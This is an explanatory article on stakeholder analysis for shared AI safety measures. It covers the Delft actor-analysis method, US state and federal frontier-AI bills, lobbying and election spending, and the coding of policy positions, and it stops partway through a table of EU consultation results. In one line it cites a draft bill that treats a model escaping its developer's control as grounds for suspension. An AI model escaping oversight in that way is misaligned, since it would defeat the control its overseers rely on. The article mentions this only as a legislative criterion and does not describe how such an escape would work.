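# Stakeholder analysis of support for and opposition to shared AI safety measures

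## What stakeholder analysis is and what it is asked to predict

Stakeholder analysis is a method for working out who can affect a decision, what each of them believes, wants and controls, and so who is likely to support or resist the decision. In July 2026 the Massachusetts Senate passed a bill that would require leading AI companies to undergo independent reviews of catastrophic risk at least every 120 days. *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026) reports that Anthropic called the proposal the strongest AI legislation in the country, while OpenAI, its main rival, warned that the reviews would delay useful models. A stakeholder analysis of the bill would have tried to predict that split before either company spoke.

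The rule of thumb that companies resist regulation would have wrongly predicted Anthropic's position in Massachusetts and both companies' positions in Illinois, where they had testified in May for a milder law.

Anthropic and OpenAI are frontier developers, companies that train some of the most capable AI models. The Massachusetts proposal is a shared safety measure because it would apply the same safety obligation to several developers. An actor in a decision about such a measure is any person, organisation or part of an organisation that has an interest in the outcome or can influence it. Actors include legislators, investors, employees, trade groups and campaigners as well as the developers.

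### From company strategy to public policy

Stakeholder analysis began as advice to managers. Hermans (2005), in *Actor analysis for water resources management*, traces it to management writers of the 1970s and early 1980s, who argued that a company had to consider more people than its owners, staff, customers and suppliers. In 1984, R. Edward Freeman defined a stakeholder as anyone who could affect whether an organisation reached its objectives, or who would be affected if it did. Ian Mitroff had published an almost identical definition the year before. Freeman's procedure had managers study how each stakeholder behaved, what it wanted and believed, and which coalitions might form, in order to win as much cooperation as possible and limit the threat from the rest.

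During the 1990s officials and consultants began using stakeholder analysis in development aid, health policy and the management of natural resources. Leon Hermans, then a doctoral researcher at Delft University of Technology (TU Delft), took it up to help engineers who were preparing a national water plan for Egypt. They did not want to write another clever proposal that would never be carried out, so he looked for a way to help them understand the people who would decide. He found that the existing guides offered tables with columns for "interests" and "influence" but little guidance on how to fill them in, and no theory for drawing conclusions about behaviour from a completed table. He called them "laundry lists", a phrase he borrowed from Mitroff.

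His remedy was to take the columns from political science, where several theories of policy making already used similar concepts. He then tried the approach in Egypt, the Netherlands, Turkey and the Philippines, and discussed in part of his last chapter why water experts did not use the results. *Actor analysis methods and their use for public policy analysts* (Hermans and Thissen, 2009) compared the wider family of methods and described a trade-off between analytic quality and practical usability. The fullest current version is a textbook that grew out of Delft course notes, *Policy Analysis of Multi-Actor Systems* (Enserink, Bots and colleagues, 2022). The Delft group prefers "actor" because some people reserve "stakeholder" for groups that have a stake but little power (*Actor Analysis*, 2010 edition), but most writers use the two words interchangeably.

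### Perceptions, values, resources and networks

Enserink and colleagues describe each actor by its perceptions, values and resources. Perceptions are what the actor believes about facts and causes, including what it believes about the other actors. The analyst records these beliefs even when they look mistaken, because they still influence what the actor does. Values are what the actor wants. Resources are what it controls and can use to get what it wants: money, skilled people, technology, information, legal authority, legitimacy, and access to the media or to other actors.

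According to Hermans, an actor's resources make an action possible, its objectives determine whether the action would have any value to it, and its perceptions determine whether it sees that the action would serve those objectives. A company that could block a bill, and would gain from blocking it, will still do nothing if its executives believe the bill already has no chance of passing.

Actors also belong to networks, which are fairly stable patterns of relations among parties that depend on one another, and they work under institutions, which are formal and informal rules. Networks and institutions shape what actors can do, but on their own they explain little about why a policy changes, so the Delft method devotes much of its analysis to individual actors.

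OpenAI and the Illinois bill SB 315 are a workable example. The bill requires developers with revenues above $500 million to publish a safety framework, follow it and hire third-party auditors, according to Shaw Local's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026).

OpenAI's stated perceptions include the belief that differing state rules produce confusion without adding safety, as Donnie Fowler, its head of US state policy, told Ryan. Its values include revenue and staying in business, as for any company, and in this field it also wants one standard instead of many. Its resources include inside knowledge of its own models, which auditors need, and policy staff who can testify in state capitals, but it has no vote or legal authority.

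OpenAI's network in Illinois included the legislators who heard that testimony and Anthropic, a competitor that testified on the same side. It also included Chamber of Progress, a trade group that opposed the bill and whose members include Google and Apple, according to an article on SoylentNews. Given all this, OpenAI's support looks unsurprising. The bill was a chance to spread a standard it could accept, and Chris Lehane, its chief of global affairs, said the company was pushing for similar laws in other states. The entry for perceptions is the weakest because it rests on what spokesmen who wanted to influence the bill chose to tell reporters.

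### Interests, objectives and positions

"Values" can refer to wants that range from very general to very specific, and much of the difficulty in forecasting comes from confusing these levels. Enserink and colleagues distinguish three levels.

An interest is something an actor wants in general, apart from any particular problem. For example, a company wants profit and continuity, and a politician wants re-election. An objective is what the actor wants to achieve in the situation at hand, in specific and preferably measurable terms. A position is narrower still and concerns one solution. Hermans uses the word for the solution or outcome that the actor prefers above the others. For forecasting, it is safest to treat a position as what an actor says or does about one measure at one date.

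In the textbook's running case, New York City's drinking water, the prediction depends heavily on whether the analyst compares the actors' interests or their objectives. The city draws unfiltered water from rural reservoirs upstate. Many of the actors, including farmers and city officials, may share an interest in clean water, so an analyst who looked only at interests would predict agreement. But they conflict over specific objectives, such as reducing farming in a certain part of the watershed.

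OpenAI, by contrast, had the same objective of a uniform standard from May to August 2026, but that objective led it to support the Illinois audits and oppose the Massachusetts reviews. An interest in profit would not have predicted the difference between OpenAI and Anthropic, because both companies have that interest.

Stakeholder analysis looks at interests because it assumes that they last. Enserink and colleagues call interests "relatively stable", but they warn that perceptions, objectives, strategies and relations change continually, so the finished analysis is a "snapshot" which the analyst should repeat after a while. Interests are therefore the one part of an actor's motives that an analyst can hope to learn from past conduct and apply to a measure that nobody has drafted yet. The textbook uses them this way, to estimate how acceptable an actor will find a given solution. If an actor's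 interests shift as quickly as its objectives do, that estimate has no basis. The assumption is more plausible for a water authority with a task fixed in statute than for a young AI company whose founders, investors and staff may want different things.

### The kinds of shared safety measure

Shared safety measures differ in who accepts the obligation and in what happens to those who break it.

A voluntary commitment is a public promise, and the usual penalty for breaking it is embarrassment. Tam's *United States*, a law-firm survey of frontier AI rules, lists the White House Accord on Super Intelligence among the voluntary, industry-led safeguards that the current US administration has favoured. An industry code is a more detailed, written set of practices that companies sign up to and that others can check them against. Some codes are tied to a law. The European Union's code of practice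 for general-purpose AI is optional, but signatories can use it to show that they meet duties under the EU's AI Act.

Binding law applies to every company within its scope, willing or not. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. An international agreement binds governments, and normally binds developers only after those governments write it into their own law.

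A developer could adopt most of these practices by itself, but it may still prefer a shared rule. If its rivals are less careful, it pays for tests, releases later and loses customers to a competitor that did neither. A rule for everyone leaves the cost of testing in place but removes much of the competitive disadvantage. Cesar Fernandez, who runs Anthropic's state and local government relations, made roughly this case for the Illinois bill. He said that the leading companies already did most of what it required, and that the law would set a "baseline that every leading AI developer is expected to meet". Mandiner's *Kikapcsolási jogot adnának az amerikai kormánynak a mesterséges intelligencia fölött* (2026) reports that Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, told the BBC that the company wanted more government involvement in overseeing AI development and wanted to be able to ease off the accelerator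 and apply the brake.

Uniformity is a separate motive, and the one OpenAI stresses. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical incident, New York gives them 72 hours, and Illinois adds outside audits. A company that mainly wants uniform rules will want a national law that displaces the state ones, which lawyers call preemption, and it will look closely at how much state law is displaced. In November 2026 Representative Lori Trahan was reworking a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, so that it would override only state laws less strict than itself (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). That bill would let states keep stricter laws, so it would satisfy a company that wants its rivals held to a minimum standard but disappoint one that wants the same rules in every state.

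Large companies may also support safety requirements out of self-interest. The article on SoylentNews suggests that they may gain from rules that they can easily meet and smaller firms cannot. Jeremy Kudon, who heads a coalition of start-ups, told Illinois legislators that audits were an "expensive requirement" for firms with few or no lawyers. The evidence for this motive is weak in Illinois, since a start-up without a lawyer is unlikely to reach the $500 million revenue threshold. The motive would matter more if later laws lowered it.

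### Saying, signing and complying

A forecast about a measure can concern what an actor will say about it, whether they will sign it or vote for it, or whether they will comply once it applies. People conflate these when they ask whether a company "supports" a measure.

Statements take little effort to make and are easy to revise. Signatures and votes have formal effect, but they do not always show what someone thinks of a particular measure. The Massachusetts Senate's *Senate Passes Economic Development Bill Investing in Housing, Research, and Responsible AI* (2026) describes a bill with $575.4 million in authorisations that included AI provisions alongside new housing rules and money for research. A senator could vote for that bill without having any opinion about AI reviews.

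Compliance depends on questions that get little attention while a measure is being debated, such as whether competent auditors exist and whether the penalty is large enough for companies to notice. New York's maximum fine of $3 million for a repeat violation is 0.6 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company the act covers, and far less for the largest. An analyst who expects compliance there should probably rely on something other than the fine, perhaps reputation or customers' concerns. Compliance also takes time to observe. The Illinois audits do not begin until 2028, so the companies' support for them in 2026 will remain untested until at least then.

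The kind of measure determines whose behaviour each forecast is about.

| Kind of measure | Who signs or votes | Who has to comply |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitment | Developers | The developers that signed |
| Industry code | Developers | The developers that signed |
| Binding law | Legislators, usually with a governor or president | Every developer within the law's scope |
| International agreement | Governments | Governments, and developers through national law |

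A voluntary commitment is stated, signed and carried out by the same company, so the company's statements are at least evidence about what it will do next. A law is decided by legislators. OpenAI can testify about a bill, but senators cast the Illinois Senate's 52–5 vote, so forecasting that vote requires analysing the senators and treating developers as one of several influences on them.

In their Delft textbook, Enserink and colleagues reserve "prediction" for attempts at absolute statements about the future and say that policy analysis deals in plausible developments. Their main summary table is meant to give an impression of how actors might react. They do not offer a way to estimate the probability that a particular company will sign a particular text by a particular date.

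### The six steps

The procedure in the 2022 textbook runs as follows:

1. Formulate the problem and name the decision arena, the setting in which actors will decide it.
2. Identify the actors.
3. Map the formal institutions and the formal relations between actors.
4. Determine each actor's interests, objectives, perceptions and resources.
5. Summarise in tables or diagrams how the actors depend on one another.
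6. Go back to the original problem formulation and revise it in the light of the findings.

The arena is an addition to the first step, which in the 2010 edition covered only the problem. Specifying the arena is useful for AI safety because the same obligation may be before a state legislature, Congress and a voluntary forum in the same month, with different actors holding the deciding votes in each.

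The procedure was built for a "problem owner", the party whose problem the analyst is trying to solve, as the sixth step shows. It ends with that party understanding its problem better and knowing whom to talk to. No step requires a forecast that events could prove wrong, so an analyst who wants one has to add it.

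## Defining the safety measure, listing the actors and weighing their resources

### Wording the measure

Stated support for "AI regulation" is poor evidence of what an actor will do, because groups on opposite sides express it. Leading the Future is a network of super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. It wants light federal rules and backs candidates who call for a national AI framework, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. Public First, a rival network, campaigns for strict rules. An analyst who asked only whether each network favoured federal AI rules would count both as supporters.

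Companies also agree easily when the wording is loose. On 29 September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, xAI, Google and Meta promised at the White House to adopt internal controls, board oversight and outside audits, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). That accord leaves the companies to regulate themselves, but they disagree over whether an agency may block a release. Anthropic had praised the strict Massachusetts reviews, but in October it was circulating its own federal bill that would deny agencies that power.

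Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* describes Anthropic's draft, under which the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to suspend a model. It could ask only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from cyberattacks, biological weapons or a model's escape from its developer's control. The FRONTIER Act in the House would let the government halt dangerous deployments, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would override state laws, impose a duty of care on AI firms and let the government block unsafe models.

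The government already had some power to stop a model. The News International reports that, according to Anthropic, export-control restrictions halted access to two of its models on 12 June 2026 and ended on 30 June. Anthropic's draft would bar every other federal agency from halting a model on its own. Depending on how courts read that ban, the bill could leave the government with less power than it has now. An entry reading "Anthropic: for regulation" would leave out that possibility.

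Groups that want regulation also reject particular versions of it. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed a draft in June that would override state AI laws for three years, and that a safety group complained it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

The analyst should write the measure down before classifying actors as supporters or opponents. Five entries are usually enough: the obligation, the companies it covers, the enforcer, the penalty and the date. The table lists them for the American AI Security Act, a bill for federal testing of AI before release. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced it on 10 November 2026. The details come from MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

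| Entry | American AI Security Act |
|---|---|
| Obligation | Give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to the model, and information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans, before first release or after a substantial modification |
| Coverage | Developers of "covered foundation models", under regulations that the Commerce Department would write |
| Enforcer | The NSA reviews models; Commerce makes the rules in coordination with the NSA and the Defense Department |
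| Penalty | In general, no deployment until the developer carries out the NSA's recommendations |
| Date | A 30-day review, with a possible 30-day extension |

The date entry needs a deadline for the forecast as well. A bill that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors have to introduce it again. A usable question would be whether Congress will enact a law with these features by the end of 2027.

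The bill also lets a developer deploy a model if the government misses its review deadline, so understaffing at the NSA could weaken the measure even if no one votes against it.

### Finding the actors

*Actor Analysis* collects several ways of searching for actors and recommends using them together, because each misses some actors. The quickest is to check laws and procedures for actors with formal positions. For this bill, that search finds the Commerce Department, the Defense Department, the NSA and the two House committees that received the bill (Energy and Commerce, and Intelligence).

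A search by reputation begins with people who know the field. The analyst asks them who matters, then asks each person they name to suggest others, which is called snowballing. This can find people who have influence but no title. Informants tend to name people they meet, though, so a search that starts with Washington lobbyists will probably find other Washington lobbyists and miss people outside their circle.

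Lobbying disclosures provide a record of participation. In the United States, companies that lobby the federal government must disclose whom they contacted and on what subjects. OpenAI's filing for July to September 2026 covered cybersecurity evaluations of its most advanced models, safety oversight and antitrust protection for sharing information with competitors. According to Infobae, the filing listed Congress, the White House, the Commerce and State departments, and the agency that assists small businesses, which few analysts would have thought of.

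All of these searches are poor at finding people who bear the consequences but take no part. To find them, the analyst has to ask who would be affected by the measure, or by having no measure. Business customers might wait up to 60 days longer for a new model, while hospitals and water utilities might, without the measure, suffer the cyberattacks that the reviews are supposed to prevent.

*Actor Analysis* also suggests working from a causal map, a diagram of what influences what. Timely reviews depend on staff with security clearances, and hiring them depends on funding, so the map identifies the legislators who set agency budgets as actors.

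Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025) have already mapped the AI industry in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*. They sort the supply chain into providers of infrastructure, data and models, intermediary services, companies that deal directly with users, and the users themselves. One company may have several roles. Google, for instance, develops models and rents out the computing power that other developers need.

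The analyst should start with a long list of actors and then cut it. *Actor Analysis* gives ten to twenty actors as a rule of thumb, because a shorter list may leave out someone important and a longer one makes the analysis unfocused. If possible, the list should include two or three actors with different roles for each important interest.

The list of actors also goes out of date. An analysis from October 2026, for example, would not have included the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. According to Lau and colleagues, House members of both parties formed the caucus in November, and it soon had more than two dozen members and planned to help write AI bills.

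### Dividing composite actors

When several parts of an organisation take part in a decision, the Delft advice is to list separately each unit that has its own objectives and responsibilities in the matter. If only one unit takes part, the analyst should list the organisation at the highest level that loses no relevant information. In the New York water case, one department could represent the city because it alone ran the water supply. Delaware County, upstream, needed two entries because one department protected soil and water while another promoted economic growth.

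"The federal government" is too broad to treat as one actor on pre-release testing. President Trump's executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary framework and explicitly did not authorise mandatory licensing, so the White House has its own policy to defend. The NSA would do the reviews and Commerce would write the rules. Commerce also licenses chip exports, but it needs splitting further only if the forecast depends on export controls.

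Congress needs at least two entries, since the House and the Senate pass bills under different rules. Committees also have their own interests. Lau and colleagues relay a report that some incoming House committee leaders lobbied against a special panel on AI to protect their jurisdictions.

A closed-model developer keeps its model on servers it controls or rents and sells access, which it can withdraw. An open-weight developer publishes the model's numerical parameters, which anyone can then copy and modify. Nobody can recall the parameters once they are published, so a review before release matters more. It is also harder to say who should go back to the NSA when a stranger modifies the model.

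Employees belong in a separate row from their employer, since they sometimes act against its executives. Personal donations also need to be distinguished from company donations. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, personally gave Public First $1 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the company gave millions to a related nonprofit but stipulated that the money could not go to elections.

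Sixteen actors remain for this measure. The commercial actors are closed-model developers, open-weight developers, cloud suppliers, chip suppliers, investors, employees and business customers. The government actors are the White House, Commerce, the NSA, the House, the Senate and the states. The others are auditors, advocacy groups and the public.

### Power, legitimacy and urgency

Management research offers another way to decide who counts. In 1997 Ronald Mitchell, Bradley Agle and Donna Wood argued that managers pay more attention to a stakeholder the more of three attributes it has: power, legitimacy and urgency.

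Hopkins and colleagues define power as the capacity to bring about intended outcomes. Actors exercise it by mobilising resources such as force, incentives, expertise or argument. Legitimacy is the general perception that an actor's conduct is proper under shared norms, and it often accompanies legal standing. Urgency is how critical and time-sensitive an actor's claim is.

The White House has power and legitimacy on pre-release testing, but little urgency while it prefers its voluntary framework. A water utility that fears an AI-assisted attack has a legitimate and urgent claim, but almost no power over the bill.

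Such claimants can gain power quickly. In June 2026 Leading the Future helped defeat Alex Bores, the author of New York's AI law, in a Democratic congressional primary. OpenAI employees objected strongly because their company's president, Greg Brockman, had given the group $25 million. He then backed out of a second $25 million donation, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. An analyst who had dropped the employees in June for lack of power would have missed their later influence.

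The Delft method counts legitimacy as one of several resources and covers how much an actor cares separately. The 1997 scheme is better for keeping weak claimants on the list, but it is less useful for forecasting a vote because none of its attributes shows whether an actor supports or opposes the measure.

Hopkins and colleagues focus on power and urgency because AI supply chains are too new for law and custom to have settled whose claims are legitimate. That reason is weaker for a federal bill, because the Constitution specifies who may vote on it and who may sign it.

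### The chart of formal authority

Formal relations are the easiest to document, so *Actor Analysis* has the analyst chart them before turning to informal influence. Its chart is a diagram in which each arrow represents a resource that one actor holds over another. The table below presents the chart for pre-release testing.

| From | To | Formal authority |
|---|---|---|
| House committees | The bill | Can amend it, advance it or let it lapse |
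| House and Senate | Commerce, NSA | Can pass the law, set budgets and hold hearings |
| President | Congress | Can sign or veto the bill |
| President | Commerce, NSA | Can direct them by executive order, within the law |
| Commerce | Developers | Can restrict exports now; would write the testing rules |
| NSA | Developers | Would review models and recommend changes |
| Federal courts | Commerce, NSA | Can hear challenges to their decisions |
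| States | Developers | Can enforce their own laws unless Congress preempts them |

The November 2026 elections changed who holds these positions. From January 2027, Democrats will have at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to Lau and colleagues. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to end debate, so a united Democratic party would still need four Republicans. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. If every member takes part, that is 290 votes in the House, 31 more than the Democrats have, and 67 in the Senate, 11 more than they have.

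A chart like this understates the influence of actors without formal powers and omits informal pressure from actors with formal powers. The president has no authority over Nvidia's board, but the board reinstated the company's chief executive in November after Trump and Vice President Vance pressed the directors. Days earlier, the board had said it did not intend to do so.

### Importance, replaceability and blocking power

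An actor's resources matter to the extent that others depend on them. The table in *Actor Analysis*, which goes back to Hanf and Scharpf (1978), rates this dependence by how important a resource is and how hard it is to replace.

| | Limited importance | Great importance |
|---|---|---|
| Hard to replace | Medium dependence | High dependence |
| Easy to replace | Limited dependence | Medium dependence |

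The textbook's example is oil. Western economies depend heavily on oil exporters, but that dependence falls as other fuels become available.

Dependence is always relative to an actor. In the Delft method that actor is the problem owner, which here could be a coalition that wants the American AI Security Act enacted and working. The choice of problem owner greatly affects the ratings. For example, AI developers depend on Nvidia's chips, but the coalition does not need them to pass a bill, and Nvidia could hardly stop the bill by refusing to sell them.

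The table leaves out actors whose power is to obstruct. Forty-one senators, for example, can prevent a final vote even though they offer the coalition nothing it could use. Under the Delft method, an actor is therefore critical if the problem owner needs its resources to succeed or if the actor can block the solution.

### Lobbying and election money

Money leaves better public records than any other resource, but readers can easily infer too much from them. In the third quarter of 2026, Nvidia reported $2.15 million of federal lobbying, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, each company's highest quarterly figure, according to Infobae. These add up to $5.79 million, but POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) puts the combined total at about $7.5 million, up 61 per cent on a year earlier. Infobae attributes the gap to accounting. Nvidia used a definition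 from tax law, while Anthropic and OpenAI used the one in the lobbying statute, so their figures are not strictly comparable.

Larger technology companies still spend more on lobbying. Meta spent $5.9 million in the same quarter, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026), and Apple spent $3.1 million, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US* (UA.News, 2026). *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet* (Digi.no) reports that Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million in the first half of the year, much as in earlier years. Over the same period, Anthropic nearly tripled its spending to $3.53 million and OpenAI nearly doubled its to $2.22 million.

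Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out that these sums do not show what a company wanted or whether it succeeded. An analyst also cannot assign them to a single bill. POGO cites a count of at least 99 AI-related bills in the current Congress.

The election figures show that some of the money supported regulation, although Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". The table gives NDTV Profit's post-election count for the two main AI-funded networks.

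| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Donors include | Marc Andreessen, Greg Brockman | Dario Amodei |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races still undecided | 10 of 17 |
| Bores primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

Judged by wins, Leading the Future did far better, but it gave much of its support to candidates in safe seats, who would have won anyway. A few days before the vote, Sledge calculated from federal records that only 5 per cent of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The networks had spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million on the Bores contest.

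The networks often lost when they took risks in the general election. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most Republicans with AI super PAC support were defeated, presumably not counting those in safe seats. The largest bet was on Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, which Trump had carried by 18 points. She lost even though Leading the Future's Republican arm and a closely linked committee spent $4.8 million on her, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

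Winning candidates did not always agree with their funders either. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now governor-elect of Florida, who later favoured state AI regulations that the group's funders oppose. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of its main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails.

The donors' personal totals are larger. Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz gave $116 million, mostly to Republicans, and Brockman and his wife gave $50 million, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026). These sums probably overlap with the networks' budgets, so adding them to those budgets would count some dollars twice. Some of the money may also have had little to do with AI.

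Election money probably helps the bill's opponents more than its supporters. NDTV Profit notes that access to lawmakers can help a group block a bill or win concessions. If all the Democrats backed the bill, opponents could lose three of the 44 Republican senators and still stop it. Public opinion helps the supporters, since two-thirds of voters in the NBC exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good. Alex Jacquez, a former Biden adviser, expects members of Congress to fear those voters more than the industry's money. But much of the voters' anger about AI concerned data centres, and it may not carry over to a bill about NSA reviews.

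### The completed table

The ratings below are from the viewpoint of the coalition behind the American AI Security Act. They are judgements, and an analyst should record the reason for each one so that others can dispute it. Lobbying figures cover the third quarter of 2026 unless an entry gives another period.

| Actor | Resources that matter here | Importance | Easy to replace? | Dependence | Critical? |
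|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-model developers | Models and knowledge of them; lobbying (Anthropic $2.11m, OpenAI $1.53m) | Great | No | High | Yes, for the reviews to work |
| Open-weight developers | Models that others copy and modify | Limited, unless Commerce covers them | No | Medium | No |
| Cloud suppliers | Computing power; lobbying (Google about $6.5m, Microsoft about $5m, first half) | Limited | No | Medium | No |
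| Chip suppliers | Chips; lobbying (Nvidia $2.15m) | Limited | No | Medium | No |
| Investors | Capital; part of Leading the Future's $54m | Limited | Yes | Limited | No |
| Employees | Skills; knowledge of what a firm withholds | Limited | No | Medium | No |
| Business customers | Revenue; experience with deployed models | Limited | Yes | Limited | No |
| White House | Signature, veto, control of agencies | Great | No | High | Yes, for enactment |
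| Commerce | Authority to write the rules | Great | No | High | Yes, for the reviews to work |
| NSA | Cleared staff; knowledge of threats | Great | No | High | Yes, for the reviews to work |
| House | Votes, hearings, budgets | Great | No | High | Yes, for enactment |
| Senate | Votes; 41 members can block | Great | No | High | Yes, for enactment |
| States | Their own AI laws | Limited | No | Medium | No |
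| Auditors | Testing skills | Limited | Yes | Limited | No |
| Advocacy groups | Expertise, attention; Public First's $63m | Great | Yes | Medium | No |
| Public | Votes; legitimacy | Limited between elections | No | Medium | No |

Six actors are critical, but at different stages. The House, the Senate and the White House decide whether the bill becomes law. If it does, the coalition depends on Commerce, the NSA and the developers to make it work. A firm that fails to stop the bill could still slow the reviews by providing poor information.

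Auditors rate low because Gottheimer wants the government to conduct reviews. According to MeriTalk, he argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace those reviews. Anthropic's draft bill would rely on independent evaluators, so they would rate as critical in a table for it.

### Actors that analysts leave out or merge

Analysts often leave their own client out of the table of actors, which *Actor Analysis* calls a common and understandable omission, since the client usually wants to learn about everyone else. But an analyst working for Gottheimer should include him. He is a founding co-chair of a House commission on AI, which is a resource, and his bill competes with Trahan's FRONTIER Act for votes and committee time. A table without him would also omit the possibility that Trahan regards him as a rival.

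Treating "industry" as one actor is a more serious mistake. The Delft chapter warns against entries as broad as "trade and industry", and the Bores primary shows why. A single row for the AI industry would list about $23 million for that race without showing that $15 million of it supported Bores.

The ratings also make it easy to neglect weak groups. A hospital or a small town's water system has nothing the coalition needs, so it would get little attention under this method. Yet such actors may be the ones the measure is meant to protect, and *Actor Analysis* warns that a focus on power can obscure the responsibility to protect them. Keeping them on the list is also practical, because weak groups can become influential. People who live near data centres would have looked unimportant in most analyses of AI policy a few years ago, but by the 2026 election 43 cities had voted to restrict data-centre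 development.

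## Reading positions from consultations and policy statements

The ratings for the American AI Security Act show which actors could help the bill or stop it, but not which side each would take. Most of the evidence of their positions is in consultation replies, policy papers, testimony and speeches. These documents are easy to collect, but actors write them to persuade, and two companies can use the same phrase for different policies. To deal with this, analysts code the documents. They decide in advance what they want to know, then record each actor's answer on a fixed scale with the passage that supports it.

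### Coding a statement

The scale should be based on the wording of the measure. For a bill on pre-release testing, the main issue is who may block a model's release, and a five-point scale is enough to distinguish the current proposals.

| Code | Position on release |
|---|---|
| 1 | No government check tied to release |
| 2 | Testing or certification before release, but no power to block |
| 3 | A court may block or suspend a model at an agency's request |
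| 4 | An agency may block a model itself |
| 5 | No release without a licence |

The American AI Security Act is coded 4 because a developer generally could not deploy a model until it had carried out the NSA's recommendations. The draft bill Anthropic was circulating in October is coded 3. The codes show only order, and the step from 1 to 2 may matter much more to a company than the step from 4 to 5, so averaging them can mislead. Audits and preemption need their own scales, since a company may welcome outside auditors and still object to any power to block deployment.

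For each statement, the coder records the speaker, date, document, audience, code, any condition and the supporting passage. Conditions are easy to overlook, and without them a company that would accept preemption only under a strict federal law would be recorded as supporting preemption outright.

A document's audience matters because companies describe the same proposal differently to different readers. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026), a white paper for federal policymakers, says that AI labs could later be required to submit their models to substantive audits. Kent Walker's post *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (2026) introduced the same proposal to the public as "independent, voluntary audits". Walker is Google's president of global affairs, so both documents are authoritative. A coder who read only his post would miss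 that the audits could become mandatory.

Coders also need to distinguish silent actors from neutral ones. An actor is neutral if it has said that it takes no side or would accept either outcome, and silent if the coder has found no statement. Coders should leave a silent actor's entry blank and exclude it from any calculation. Entering a 3 on a five-point scale would assign a moderate position to an actor that may be undecided, may oppose the measure privately or may have set out its view in a document the coder has not opened.

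Two people should code the same documents separately, from the same written definitions, and then report how often they agreed. The raw percentage can flatter them when one label is very common. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for that:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is the agreement coders would reach by assigning labels at random in their usual proportions. If each marks 90 per cent of statements as supportive, they would agree on 82 per cent by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). An observed agreement of 91 per cent then gives a kappa of only 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Weighted kappa suits ordered scales because it treats a disagreement between 4 and 5 as smaller than one between 1 and 5.

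The coders should calculate agreement before they discuss their differences. If agreement is low, they should rewrite the definitions and test them on new documents. High agreement means the coders understood the definitions in the same way, but it isn't evidence that the company meant what it wrote.

Software can replace some of this work. *Identifying stakeholder motivations in normative AI governance* (Heymans and Heyman, 2024) reviews 27 studies that offer methods for finding out what stakeholders want. In one, researchers labelled passages on Dutch youth policy with the values they expressed and ranked the values by their share of the passages. Another estimated interest groups' positions on a European proposal to cut cars' carbon dioxide emissions using Wordfish, a program that places documents along a line according to how often they use particular words. Wordfish needs no hand coding,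 but the analyst has to work out afterwards what the line measures. AI companies share so much vocabulary that Wordfish could place two of them close together even if they disagree about who may stop a release.

### The European consultation of 2020

Consultations avoid some of these problems when every respondent answers the same questions on the same scale. The European Commission ran such a consultation from February to June 2020 on the white paper that preceded the AI Act, and the political scientists Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith used the answers to compare businesses with other organisations.

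The Commission received 1,216 contributions. The researchers removed 460 that did not identify the respondent, 119 from outside the EU and 132 from private citizens, which left 505. Businesses and their associations supplied 201 of these, about a quarter of which came from the technology sector.

Respondents rated items from 1 ("not important at all") to 5 ("very important"). The researchers averaged six ratings of possible harms, such as discrimination or danger to safety, into a score for concern. They averaged another six into a score for regulatory stringency. The second six covered mandatory requirements on training data, record-keeping, information about a system's purpose, accuracy, human oversight, and liability and safety.

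| Group | Concern about AI | Regulatory stringency |
|---|---|---|
| Business | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Academic institutions | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| NGOs | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Others, including trade unions and public authorities | 4.57 | 4.76 |

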